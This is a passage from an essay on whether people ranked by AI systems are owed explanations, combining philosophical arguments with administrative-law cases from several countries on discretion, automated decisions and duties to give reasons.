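Babic and colleagues draw a different lesson from the comparison with people. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. An appeal court normally reviews the reasons in a judge's written opinion and doesn't investigate what else may have influenced her. In the same way, they argue, a hospital that puts a kidney patient low in the queue owes him a justification, which might refer to his need and his chance of a successful transplant. People should work out this justification by moral reasoning, and it needn't describe how the algorithm reached its output.

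This proposal is attractive where only one order is defensible, because a sound justification then shows that the patient is in the right place, whatever the algorithm did. But sensible clinicians could put either Ana or Ruth first, so the clinic could write a respectable justification for either order. Suppose the model put Ana third because of her doctor's clumsy English. The clinic could still truthfully say that Ruth has waited longer, and Ana would never discover the fault.

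### Explanations that people cannot use

Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that lay people could do much with explanations of algorithms. They argue that interpreting an explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and that we can't assume lay people have these (reported in Huang and Grote 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*). If so, explanations may not protect self-advocacy, and the third step of Vredenburgh's argument fails.

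Vredenburgh considers a version of this problem. An accurate explanation may be too complicated to use, while a simple one may be misleading. Tailoring explanations to each person might help, but it would cost institutions too much. She proposes giving people free experts and advocates instead. When Indiana tried automating welfare decisions, claimants received denial notices that cited "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Before that, they could phone a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing.

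The liver scheme supports both sides. Sarah Meredith needed no statistics to use the web calculator, but she found it by luck, and it used a fixed formula. An adviser who has only a language model's ranking, without reasons, is little better placed than the patient.

### Demands that institutions cannot meet

Other critics deny that the burden is tolerable. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the right to explanation*, argues that the moral case for a right to explanation calls for something automated systems may be unable to provide. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider several versions of the right, covering both single decisions and whole systems. They conclude that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than the alternatives at securing what its supporters want. They accept that occasionally only an explanation would expose an unjustified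 decision, but think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

Ana's case is some evidence for them, because she only needs to see her record to find the wrong entry about her job. Specialists found the liver scheme's strange treatment of cancer by testing simulated patients, and no letter to an individual patient would have revealed it. Mei's complaint is harder to resolve in these ways, because her record is accurate and she wants to know whether anyone gave weight to her son. As Buijsman observes, a person can accept the facts but dispute the reasoning, and then data and performance figures are not enough.

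Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, add an objection that applies particularly to judgment. In some decisions, nobody can list the criteria in advance. A director casting a play, for example, may recognise the right actor only when he walks in. Cordasco and Véliz argue that in such cases, requiring explanations that are both true and independently checkable makes decisions less accurate, whether people or AI make them. Self-advocacy alone therefore can't support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require reasons in particular cases. The objection is serious for university admissions, where tutors may be looking for promise they couldn't define beforehand, but less so for the skin clinic, where doctors can list most of what makes a case urgent.

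Vredenburgh accepts that some processes are too complex to summarize accurately. But when the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to meet the rules. The institution would then have to give up the tool. This seems right for a clinic that could use the mixed design and rank its patients by a published formula, because it can't excuse the lack of an explanation by pointing to the complexity of a tool it chose.

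A clinic that chooses an explainable tool loses whatever accuracy the opaque one would have added. If that loss were large, patients with serious illnesses would be ranked less accurately so that other patients could have explanations, and they could reasonably object. Buijsman notes that studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so a clinic should measure the difference before it relies on this argument.

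### Assurance that the whole system works

Ranked people may not need individual reasons if somebody competent has established that the system is reliable and fair, just as airline passengers trust that inspectors have checked the engines. Huang and Grote describe how this could work. Experts test, audit and monitor the model, and the public receives assurance that they have done so, for instance through a model card, a short document that describes how the model performs and which value judgments went into it. Huang and Grote distinguish this assurance from what a person needs to contest a decision. Buijsman discusses other philosophers who hold that sufficient reliability makes explanations unnecessary.

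If they are right, explanations are not the best protection, and Vredenburgh's third step fails for a second reason. Audits can find faults that no patient could. A clinic that examines 10,000 letters may discover that clumsy English lowers people's ranks, but Ana can examine only her own. Vredenburgh herself relies on statistical patterns to detect discrimination, since each unfair decision may look acceptable by itself. Assurance also requires no effort from patients, who may be too ill to study an explanation.

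But a model that categorizes 95% of letters correctly makes 500 mistakes in 10,000, and the clinic can truthfully give all 500 patients the same assurance. Buijsman argues more generally that information about a system helps people object to the system, but not to individual mistakes that leave the system acceptable overall.

A model's accuracy can also be a poor guide to the accuracy of the people who use it. Buijsman cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task and did worse than those with a 75% accurate system. So an honest assurance would have to cover the clinic's staff as well as its model. Buijsman hopes explanations would keep reviewers alert, but acknowledges that current explanation methods have made little or no difference in many experiments.

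Dishaw (2025) rejects assurance on principle. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. On this view, even an excellent audit wouldn't justify Mei's ranking, just as the official's sound appointment didn't justify refusing the claim. Dishaw is also among the philosophers who think self-advocacy can't support the right without something more fundamental behind it.

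The clinic says that it ranks by need, so a patient whose need it has misjudged has a complaint that the loser of a fair lottery does not. That is a good reason to want an answer about the individual case as well as an audit. A defender of assurance could answer that a fair procedure justifies its results, as it does in a lottery, but no fact about Ana is supposed to affect the result of a lottery.

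### A referral, a university place and a support ticket

The arguments are strongest for medical referrals. Most patients can't switch to another health service, and a mistake may mean months of pain or a late cancer diagnosis. Babic and colleagues also think a patient might have a rights-based claim to a justification when a sensitive decision concerns scarce medical care. Together these arguments support telling a patient which considerations decided her place in the ranking and giving her someone who can help her respond. They don't support a right to see other patients' letters, or to see the model's inner workings, which would be no use to her.

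A university place matters a lot too, but Vredenburgh allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits, as long as everyone is equally well placed to compete for them. A sixteen-year-old choosing her subjects gains more from clear criteria than from reasons given two years later, when she can no longer change her choice. For decisions between the most serious and the most trivial, Babic and colleagues suggest that people could apply for a justification but would not receive one automatically, which would suit admissions well. The case for individual reasons would be stronger if every university used the same model. Vredenburgh similarly says that personal explanations of credit decisions matter less if banks use several scoring models.

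A customer who waits until tomorrow for a reply about a late parcel has lost very little, and she can buy elsewhere next time. Vredenburgh's right doesn't apply at such low stakes, and a shop sorting its inbox isn't exercising the state power that concerns Sarid and Ben-Zvi. Checking that the explanation of each customer's place is true might also take staff longer than answering the question about the parcel. The shop still mustn't claim to answer messages in order of arrival if subscribers go first, or push people back because of their race. These duties concern how it runs the whole queue, and assurance can cover them.

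Vredenburgh's argument extends to private companies that people cannot realistically avoid. If a bank has frozen a woman's account and her rent is due on Friday, she can't switch banks in time, and her place in the bank's queue may determine whether she keeps her home. The bank may therefore owe her reasons that it doesn't owe to someone asking for a new card design.

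## Discretion in administrative law

A bank that freezes an account answers mainly to contract, consumer and equality law. A public hospital, a state university or a council also answers to administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers. Much of that law concerns discretion. If a statute leaves several outcomes open, a court won't normally choose between them, but it will check how the public body made its choice.

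English courts check how public bodies use their discretion through judicial review, and they look for certain faults. One is that the wrong person decided. A council with the power to license street traders can't let the largest stallholder pick who gets a pitch. Another is that the public body considered something irrelevant or ignored something relevant. The stock example is a school that dismisses a teacher for having red hair. Courts normally leave the weight of each relevant factor to the public body, so a clinic may decide that pain counts for more than waiting time, or the reverse. A public body also goes wrong if it "fetters" its discretion, which means committing itself in advance so that it no longer considers the individual case.

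### The gas cylinders

The leading English case on fettering is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords. A 1966 Act gave the Board of Trade, a government department, the power to make grants towards new industrial plant, normally 20% of the cost. British Oxygen spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders, at about £20 each. The Board had a rule against paying grants for items that cost less than £25, so the company stood to lose at least £800,000.

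British Oxygen argued that the Board could not make a rule about how to use its discretion. Lord Reid disagreed. He thought that a large authority with many similar applications would almost certainly develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule". He had no objection, provided the authority was always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Listening didn't require an oral hearing. The Board's officials had carefully considered the company's arguments, so the Board could keep its £25 rule.

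Lawyers cite the case as authority against rigid policies, although the public body that applied the rigid policy won. On Lord Reid's reasoning, the skin clinic may rank its patients by a points formula. It breaks the law if it refuses to hear about Mei's disabled son because the formula gives carers no points, or if its form has no space for her to mention him. But the clinic may still leave her in fifth place after hearing and considering what she says. Once it has heard from a hundred carers, it may also adopt a policy on them.

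Courts vary in how strictly they apply the principle. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (Williams, 2022) describes both strict and lenient cases, including some in which judges accepted a fairly automatic use of a policy. English councils have used scoring systems to allocate support to disabled people, and the courts found these lawful largely because the result was only a starting point that staff could change.

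### Who has decided when a model ranks

The law gives the decision to the hospital and the people it authorises. If the clinic simply books the first twelve patients on a language model's list, none of those people has considered Mei, even though the model processed her whole letter, including the part about her son. Using the model this way may therefore be unlawful. The formula may be unlawful for a different reason, which is that the clinic refuses to listen to her.

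In England, officials can usually exercise a power that a statute gives to their minister. In *AI and Public Law*, a November 2025 lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court warns that nobody can assume the same for software, since legislators were rarely thinking about automated decisions when they wrote the statutes (Sales, 2025). A public body must therefore ask first whether it has the power to use software in its decisions. This may be easy to answer if a person actively decides with a computer's help, but it is much harder if people only supervise the system and take no part in individual cases.

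English law has long allowed decision-makers to take advice, as long as the adviser doesn't dictate the result. In *Lavender*, a 1970 case that Sales cites, the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made the decision. A clinic with a fixed practice of following the model's ranking would be in much the same position.

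Sales suggests that using AI could be lawful if a human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. At the skin clinic, those data are the letters. If the hospital gives a consultant half an hour to approve sixty rankings, she has thirty seconds for each, which is too little time to read the letter. If she reads only the top twelve, no human has decided about the patient in forty-fifth place. Sales gives the example of a triage system that raises red flags for closer human consideration. Such a system would still lack meaningful oversight of the patients without a flag if no human looked at them.

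Williams points to a stricter approach from Wisconsin, where the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending when sentencing, but not to treat it as decisive. Judges also had to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. A clinic could copy this by having the consultant record how urgent she thinks each case is before she sees the model's order. That would take most of the time the model was supposed to save, but she could do it only for a random sample and for the patients near the cutoff.

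Human review doesn't fix every fault in the use of an automated system. South Wales Police used facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist, and at least two humans had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The Court of Appeal still found against the force in 2020, partly because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. As Williams explains, the force itself had a legal duty to investigate this, and it could not meet that duty by having people check individual matches.

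The rule about relevant factors is also difficult to apply to a model. Williams imagines a public decision that depends on how someone voted in the 2016 Brexit referendum. According to marketing data, HP Sauce was Leave voters' favourite brand, so a computer could predict votes partly from shopping. Buying sauce is hard to accept as a relevant consideration, however good the predictions were. A language model may have learned similar associations in training, and the clinic may not know what they are.

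Nobody at the clinic has chosen the weights either. Ana would probably lose a challenge to the weighing itself, but she could argue that no authorised person had set the weights. A court is more willing to examine who made a decision than the weighing behind it.

### Whether an algorithm can exercise discretion

McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm is never a site of discretion. Drawing mainly on Canadian law, McCann treats discretion as a duty as well as a power. An official who has it must reason in good faith about the particular case, consider the factors the legislature cared about, and remain able to rethink the criteria. An algorithm's output may be unpredictable, but that doesn't amount to discretion, since a dice roll is unpredictable too. On this account, the discretion belongs to the people who decide to use the algorithm,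 choose it, design it, prepare its inputs and act on its results.

McCann sees no problem in automating decisions that require no judgment, such as British Columbia's lottery for moose hunting. Where the law expects discretion, an algorithm may only assist. McCann's example is an animal shelter that uses one to recommend whether to approve applications to adopt a dog. An employee looks at what the algorithm highlighted, reads the rest of the form for reasons to decide otherwise, and then follows the recommendation. McCann thinks the employee has exercised discretion. But if the shelter demanded so many decisions a day that nobody could manage without the algorithm, staff might stop forming their own opinions.

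*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) gives the example of a health inspector with hundreds of fruit shops to choose from, who may pick one because it has had rotten fruit before or because she remembers walking past it. Covilla argues that a computer can make this choice without a human involved, by finding patterns in past inspections. He would not let it impose a fine, because that could harm the owner's rights. He would also keep AI away from policy decisions, such as what a public body should buy and how much to spend. He wants a human to deal with challenges to automated decisions, and he wants judges to be less deferential when an agency uses an off-the-shelf system not designed for its legal task.

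McCann and Covilla disagree mainly about when a person has to think about the case. McCann requires it before the decision, while Covilla would sometimes accept it afterwards, if someone complains. Covilla's approach seems reasonable for inspections, since a shop owner has no right to be left alone. It is much weaker for the skin clinic, where a patient in the wrong place in the queue may lose months, and most would never complain because they wouldn't know that anything was wrong. The limits Covilla sets may rule out this use, although a hospital could reply that nobody has a right to a particular place in the queue.

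McCann describes algorithms as containing pre-programmed meaning that shuts out alternatives. That description fits a points formula better than a language model, which can respond to Mei's son even if no one planned for his case. That doesn't mean the model has discretion, because the hospital still holds the legal power.

### Are the model's instructions a policy?

If the clinic tells its model to put the greatest clinical need first, and to favour whoever has waited longer when two cases are close, it has stated how it will use its discretion for everyone on the list. That looks like a policy, and English law often requires public bodies to disclose such policies. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office had published a policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences, but secretly applied a different policy of detaining nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held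 this unlawful. People need to know the real policy to argue that it shouldn't apply to them or that officials have applied it wrongly.

A policy can help people even if they have never heard of it. Sales notes that people sometimes have a right to a decision under the policy that the state has adopted. He cites *Mandalia* (2015), in which a student applied for a visa with bank statements that covered too few days. An internal instruction told caseworkers to ask for the missing statements, but the caseworker refused the application without asking, and the student won the case. By the same reasoning, Ana could complain if the clinic had instructed the model to consider waiting time and the model failed to do so.

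Publishing only the instructions that look important is risky. An instruction to return the answer as a table is not a policy in any ordinary sense, but the test on triage notes showed that one clarifying sentence can greatly change a model's accuracy, so even an instruction that looks minor may move patients up or down. Publishing the whole text would be simpler. Some family doctors would write their letters to suit it, but some already know which words get a patient seen quickly, and open instructions would at least give the others the same chance.

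French law comes closer to requiring this. *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) compares how several legal systems would treat a restaurant owner whose online grant application is blocked without explanation. In the French part, Maximilien Lanna explains that public bodies with more than 50 staff must publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. The person concerned can also ask for the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting in her case. A clinic could disclose the instructions it gives its triage system, but it has no list of weights to disclose.

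France has special disclosure rules for university admissions, which the Constitutional Council examined in decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020. Students apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, and a committee for each course ranks the applicants, often with the help of a local algorithm. A students' union wanted to see these algorithms. The law exempted universities from the usual duty to publish them, to keep the committees' deliberations confidential, though applicants could ask for the criteria and reasons in their own case. The Council upheld the exemption on the condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publish the criteria it used and the extent to which it used algorithms.

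The union therefore won everyone the right to see the criteria, but not the algorithms. Applicants learn which criteria a committee used only after the round ends, which helps next year's applicants but not them. If a committee used a language model, it could comply by disclosing this and listing "academic results, motivation and fit with the course". Applicants would still not know how the model weighed these criteria against each other.

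### Countries that draw the line at judgment

According to Ludwigs and Velling, § 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) has restricted fully automated decisions since 1 January 2017. A computer may issue an administrative act on its own only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". In Covilla's example of a fruit shop, choosing between a fine and closing the shop is discretion, because the law offers several consequences. A margin of assessment exists where the law lets the authority's own view prevail on whether the conditions for acting are met, such as whether the fruit counts as rotten.

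German law recognises a margin of assessment only in limited classes of case. Judges usually treat even a vague term as having one correct meaning, which they can check for themselves. So § 35a allows a computer to apply some standards if a legislature authorises it. The section covers only decisions made without any human involvement, so a clinic could try to avoid it by having someone approve the list. It also covers only administrative acts, which have to settle a person's rights or duties. A university's refusal of a place probably does that, but a provisional position in a queue may not, even if the person never reaches the front.

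The state of Baden-Württemberg has added a duty that resembles Lord Reid's. A law passed by its parliament (Landtag Baden-Württemberg, 2021) requires an authority that automates its decisions to take account of significant facts a person reports that the automatic procedure would miss. So even when a computer applies a strict rule, an official needs some way to learn about a case like Mei's. Germany shows little sign of changing § 35a. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), a committee report on amending the Act, lists changes concerning e-mail and other electronic communication but none to that section.

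Finland changed its Administrative Procedure Act on 1 May 2023, after the parliamentary ombudsman's office criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. An authority may now automate a decision only if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration. The computer must follow processing rules that humans have written beforehand, so a language model may not decide alone by its own judgment. The person must generally also be able to ask the authority to reconsider.

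The German test is based on the legal power, while the Finnish one lets an authority separate simple cases from difficult ones under the same power. Finland's approach suits a benefits office that receives thousands of routine claims and a few strange ones, but the strange ones are hard to recognise. If the form collects only age, income and address, Mei's case will look routine, so the authority has to include an open question and have someone read the answers.

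Estonian courts considered the issue in a series of cases about logging permits. In the Estonian part of Zußner and Wang, Katrin Nyman-Metcalf describes two December 2022 judgments of the Tallinn Administrative Court. The challengers, backed by a campaigning organisation, argued that AI had made the decisions and that the law doesn't permit this where there is room for discretion. The court held that an authority remains responsible for the legality and justification of its decision even if a computer program proposed it. But the forestry authority hadn't used AI, and its electronic tools had left staff free to exercise their discretion, so the court ruled on who is responsible but not on how much a model may do. Covilla reports that Estonia also considered letting expert systems, which follow rules written by people, make some discretionary decisions. Critics thought the draft proposal was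 too cautious about newer technology and not careful enough about cases that need human judgment.

### Conditions in France and Italy

A 2018 French law widened the range of individual decisions that public bodies could base solely on an algorithm. Senators argued that officials would be giving up their power to assess people's situations. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. An authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm worked in their case, and it can't decide an appeal using the algorithm alone. The Council concluded that authorities can't base such decisions solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

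A language model's parameters usually stay the same until the developer releases a new version, so a university that tested and approved each version might comply with the ban on self-revision. The university would have more trouble meeting the duty to explain. Lanna concludes that if public bodies can't explain a machine-learning system, they can use it only to support a human decision. A French skin clinic would face a further obstacle, because the 2018 law excluded health data from decisions based solely on an algorithm.

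Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has been more willing to allow automation. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some teachers ended up in distant provinces or at a level of school they hadn't chosen, while lower-ranked colleagues did better, and the teachers affected couldn't find out why. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State found for the teachers. It regarded the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form, so the people affected must be able to know it and a judge must be able to review it fully. It also held that the public body must settle any discretionary questions when it designs the software, because the software has no discretion of its own.

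In December of the same year, the Council of State went further in judgment 8472. It saw no reason to confine algorithms to decisions without discretion, provided that people can learn how the algorithm works, a human can check and overrule it, and it doesn't discriminate. It did not accept a supplier's wish for secrecy as a reason to withhold how the software works. Italy thus accepts in principle something that § 35a forbids in Germany. But a published points formula would meet the Italian conditions much more easily than a language model, which follows no written rule when it ranks people, even though anyone can read its instructions.

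### When a letter is not a decision

These cases assume that a person or a system has made a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian court held that there had been no decision. A taxpayer negotiating over a large debt received a letter from the tax office saying he could settle by paying about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January 2015. He paid on time, but the tax office then told him he still owed interest. An official had typed some details into a template system and hadn't checked the letter it generated.

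Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office, holding that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The official had never concluded that the taxpayer could be excused from paying interest, so the letter wasn't a decision and didn't bind the tax office. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought automated systems were making it unrealistic to insist on a mental process, and that an agency shouldn't be able to disown an apparent decision by pointing to what an official was or wasn't thinking.

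The majority's test could badly hurt the people being ranked. If a model's letter offered Ana an appointment, the clinic could withdraw it by showing that no one had considered her case. If the letter turned her down, the clinic could argue that there was no decision for her to challenge. Her best reply would be that the clinic still owed her a decision. Austrian law would avoid this difficulty, as Matthias Zußner explains, by treating the restaurant owner's blocked grant application as a formal rejection, which the owner could challenge in an administrative court. Sales expects that UK judges will have to work out whether a system's output counts as a decision under the particular statute.

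### What judicial review can examine

Even where there is plainly a decision, English judicial review is an awkward way to investigate a model. Judges usually work from written statements, without live witnesses or experts. They normally rely on the public body's duty of candour instead of ordering it to hand over documents. That duty requires it to give the court a full account of the relevant facts, including those that hurt its case. This works tolerably well for a dispute about what a statute means, but less well if the hospital itself doesn't know why its model ranked Ana third.

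Sales thinks courts already have many of the tools they need. They can ask whether the public body had the power to automate, whether an official considered the case, and whether the inputs had a justifiable connection to the purpose of the decision. They should also examine how accurate the system is in use and what it leaves out. Courts can already admit expert evidence where someone alleges a serious technical error in the reasoning. Sales expects them to need more of it, along with cross-examination and confidential access to commercial code, all of which take time and money.

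The deadline is a particular problem for the claimant, who must act promptly and no later than three months after the grounds for her claim arise. If Ana suspects that her doctor's clumsy English lowered her place in the ranking, she depends on the clinic or its supplier to test the model, and three months may pass before she finds anyone to ask. Sales proposes that judges extend the deadline more readily in such cases. He also suggests that the duty of candour should apply before a claim begins, because the claimant needs information about the system to show that she has an arguable case.

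Faults that affect many people are even harder to address. The Administrative Court has no formal process for examining all the claims about the same algorithm together, and Sales recommends test cases or group litigation. He is wary of asking judges to decide whether a whole system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that courts are badly equipped for the statistical work this would involve, and that running administrative systems is the government's job. Sales would instead require the public body to explain the system and its results if there are signs of a wider fault. That would help Ana more than most of his other proposals, since the clinic holds nearly all the evidence. But he is a judge who made this proposal outside court, so it doesn't bind anyone.

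A court that finds a decision unlawful must also choose a remedy. If the clinic's model has marked down clumsy letters for two years, thousands of patients may have the same claim as Ana. Judges have declared that the law must prevail even if chaos follows, but Sales found it hard to identify a case in which a judge had made an order expecting it to cause chaos. He suggests orders that do justice to the claimant while giving the public body time to repair an expensive and generally effective system. Ana could therefore win her case while the clinic kept using the model to rank other patients.

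## The legal duty to give reasons

If Ana wants to challenge her place in the order, the easiest evidence for her to get would be a letter from the clinic explaining why she came third. Whether a public body has to send one depends on the country and the kind of decision. An English council must give written reasons for refusing permission for a loft conversion, but it usually doesn't have to tell a resident why it left their street off the list for new benches.

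### When reasons are due, and how good they must be

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Statutes require reasons for many decisions, and judges require them where fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords applied that fairness test to prisoners serving life sentences for murder, whose minimum terms the Home Secretary had set without explanation. Lord Mustill thought that a prisoner who knew only the facts of his crime and the length of the term had "virtually no means of ascertaining" whether the decision had gone wrong. The House therefore required the Home Secretary to give reasons, so that a court could detect errors it had the power to correct.

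The UK Supreme Court followed *Doody* in 2017, in a dispute over a plan for 521 homes and other buildings near Dover, partly in a protected landscape. The council's planning officers wanted fewer houses and warned that landscaping would do little to hide them. Councillors approved the full scheme on the basis that screening would keep the harm to a minimum, but never explained why they disagreed with the officers. The council had broken a specific statutory duty to give reasons. The court added that fairness would have required reasons even without that duty, because the scheme was controversial, it departed from important policies, and nobody could work out the councillors' reasons from the officers' report. By the same logic, Mei would have a stronger claim to reasons if her family doctor had marked her referral urgent and the clinic had still put her last.

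English courts judge whether reasons are adequate using Lord Brown's summary in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), another planning case. The reasons must let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and leave out minor points, but they are inadequate if they leave a substantial doubt about whether the authority made a legal mistake, such as misunderstanding its own policy. They should also help an unsuccessful developer judge the chances of a different scheme. A claimant who shows that the reasons were inadequate wins only if this substantially harmed her interests.

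Canadian law on the subject starts with Mavis Baker, who had overstayed her visa and wanted to apply for permanent residence without leaving the country. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness requires written reasons when a decision matters greatly to the person, when a statute gives her a right of appeal, and in some other circumstances. Lang (2021), in *Reviewing Algorithmic Decision Making in Administrative Law*, lists the five factors that determine how much procedure a public body owes her:

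- the nature of the decision and how the body makes it
- the statute under which the body acts
- the importance of the decision to the person
- what she could legitimately expect
- the procedure that the body itself has chosen

In *Newfoundland Nurses* (2011), the court held that a public body that gives poor reasons has not breached its duty of fairness, as long as it has given some. Since *Vavilov* (2019), courts have been more likely to overturn a decision with poor reasons, on the ground that it is unreasonable. They judge reasonableness mainly by the reasons, which must follow a coherent line of thought, fit the facts and the law, and deal with the person's main arguments. The more severe the consequences for the person, the more the public body has to explain.

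Section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an American federal agency that denies a written application to promptly notify the applicant and briefly state its grounds, unless it is confirming an earlier denial or the grounds are obvious. This duty applies, for example, when a rafting company is denied a permit for a national park. The Act doesn't cover state universities or private hospitals.

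The US Constitution requires more when a government takes away something to which a person is legally entitled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a family's welfare payments without first telling them why and hearing their side. The official who decided also had to state the reasons and the evidence behind them, though not in a full legal opinion. *Goldberg* helps people who already receive a benefit, but it does little for someone competing for a university place, because she has no entitlement to it.

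Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own institutions and agencies to give reasons for their decisions. Pesch (2025) explains in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* that they must state the relevant facts, the legal rules and the considerations that decided the matter. The reasons must be clear enough for the person to challenge the decision and for a court to review it, but they can be shorter when the decision follows the institution's settled practice. Article 41 doesn't bind a hospital in Lyon or Hamburg, but national law often contains a similar duty. German authorities, for example, must normally attach reasons to their written decisions.

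### Three letters to Mei

Suppose the clinic with two appointments and five patients has to tell Mei that she didn't get one. It could send her boilerplate:

> Thank you for your referral. After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you an appointment at present.

It could give her a generic reason:

> We had two appointments and five referrals. We gave priority to the patients with the greatest clinical need, taking into account severity and time already waited. Other patients had a greater need than you.

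Or it could give her an individual one:

> Your doctor describes a mild condition, and you have waited one month past our target. You told us you are the only carer for your disabled son and can no longer lift him. We took this into account but gave more weight to severity and waiting time. One of the patients who received an appointment has a much more severe condition, and the other has waited two months longer than you.

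One can quickly tell these apart by asking who else could have received the same letter. Any clinic could send the boilerplate to any patient it turned away. The generic letter could go to Ana, Idris or Mei, though it at least tells them which factors counted. Only Mei could receive the individual letter, and she can use it to contest the decision. If she has waited four months past the target, she can prove it. If she thinks the clinic should give carers more weight, she knows she has to argue that.

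The main point Mei raised was about her son, so only the individual letter is adequate under the *Porter* test. But the test applies once a public body has a duty to give reasons, and what it requires varies with the kind of decision.

The individual letter also used to be stronger evidence that a person had considered Mei's case, because a clerk could hardly have written it without reading her file. A language model can write her letter, and everyone else's, in seconds, whether or not her son affected her rank.

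### Competitions and academic judgment

English courts require much less explanation when people compete for something. In 2003 the Court of Appeal considered a case against the Millennium Commission, which distributed lottery money. The Commission had turned down a charity called the Asha Foundation because other applications were more attractive, and the charity wanted to know in what way. According to the Law Gazette's *Law reports*, the court said that the Commission must give details if an application fails the eligibility criteria, but if an eligible application loses on merit, it need only record that it preferred others, because explaining more would be an undue burden and impracticable.

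Under this approach, the clinic's generic letter would be enough, and perhaps more than enough. A court might ask more of a hospital, because a medical appointment matters more to a patient than a building grant does to a charity. But hospitals also sort far more referrals than the Commission sorted applications, and the court gave great weight to the burden of giving reasons. With language models, writing individual reasons takes very little work, but checking that they are true takes a person as much work as before.

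The older, academic case is *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, a 1993 High Court decision usually cited by its 1994 law report. A postgraduate dental college challenged the rating of its research. Specialist panels had assessed each department in the country partly on its publications, and a core of typically five to eight members was responsible for each grade. The college received a 2 without explanation, and this rating directly affected its government funding.

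A summary of the case under its earlier name, *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, quotes Mr Justice Sedley as saying that reasons can "concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions" and alert the recipient to a flaw. He recognised two main grounds for a duty to give reasons. Some subjects, such as personal liberty, matter so much in law that reasons are always required. Other decisions appear so strange that they call for an explanation. The Institute's rating met neither description. Sedley held that fairness alone does not require reasons for a decision that is no more than an informed exercise of academic judgment.

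A university that ranks applicants with a language model might reason from this case as follows:

1. Fairness doesn't require reasons for academic judgments.
2. Deciding which applicants show most promise is an academic judgment.
3. The model ranks applicants by promise.
4. Fairness therefore doesn't require reasons for the model's ranking.

The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Sedley excused specialists from giving reasons when they had applied their own knowledge to the work in front of them. Tutors who read the applications and treat the model's score as one consideration among several are still exercising academic judgment. But if they admit the top two hundred on the list, it is hard to name an expert whose judgment would entitle the university to the same exemption.

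The university could reply that its academics chose the model, wrote its instructions and checked its rankings against their own. But those are judgments about the tool, and an unsuccessful applicant wants to know why her own application failed. She could fairly object that approving the model without reading her application is like approving a marking scheme without reading the exam scripts.

The funding council also argued that nobody could break a panel's collective view down into separate reasons. The court criticised this argument, as Times Higher Education's *Judgement day for dentistry experts* reported. A university that used a model would be tempted to make much the same excuse by pointing to the model's billions of parameters when an applicant asked for reasons.

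Later cases have trimmed the exception without removing it. The UK Supreme Court cited Sedley's judgment in the Dover case for the general rule that fairness sometimes requires reasons. Estates Gazette reports a housing case in which judges used his approach to reject a complaint about a council's decision on a damp house. Universities, however, can't put a decision out of reach just by calling it academic:

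- Courts can review admissions where a school's power is public. Tan (1994), in *Law Report*, describes a challenge to a state-funded technology college that chose pupils partly by how likely they were to benefit. The judge accepted that he could review the decision, as he could not have done for a private school, and then found it lawful.
- Someone else may question the label. The English complaints scheme for students excludes academic judgment, as the Court of Appeal has noted. But when a university ended a woman's medical studies, the High Court held that the scheme's adjudicator could look critically at the claim that this was an academic judgment, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The adjudicator could also ask whether the university had ignored relevant matters.
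- Procedure is a separate question. In the High Court's *Nash v Chelsea College Of Art & Design* (2001), an art student complained that examiners had not properly considered the deaths of her mother and grandmother. The judge didn't have to decide whether the appeal committee owed her reasons, but he thought the seriousness of the complaint and the formality of the procedure pointed that way. A brief summary was enough.

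When Aletta Nash asked to appeal, the Court of Appeal still relied on Sedley's guidance. In the passage published by the free judgment database BAILII, the court stressed that the case involved an academic body, not a local authority.

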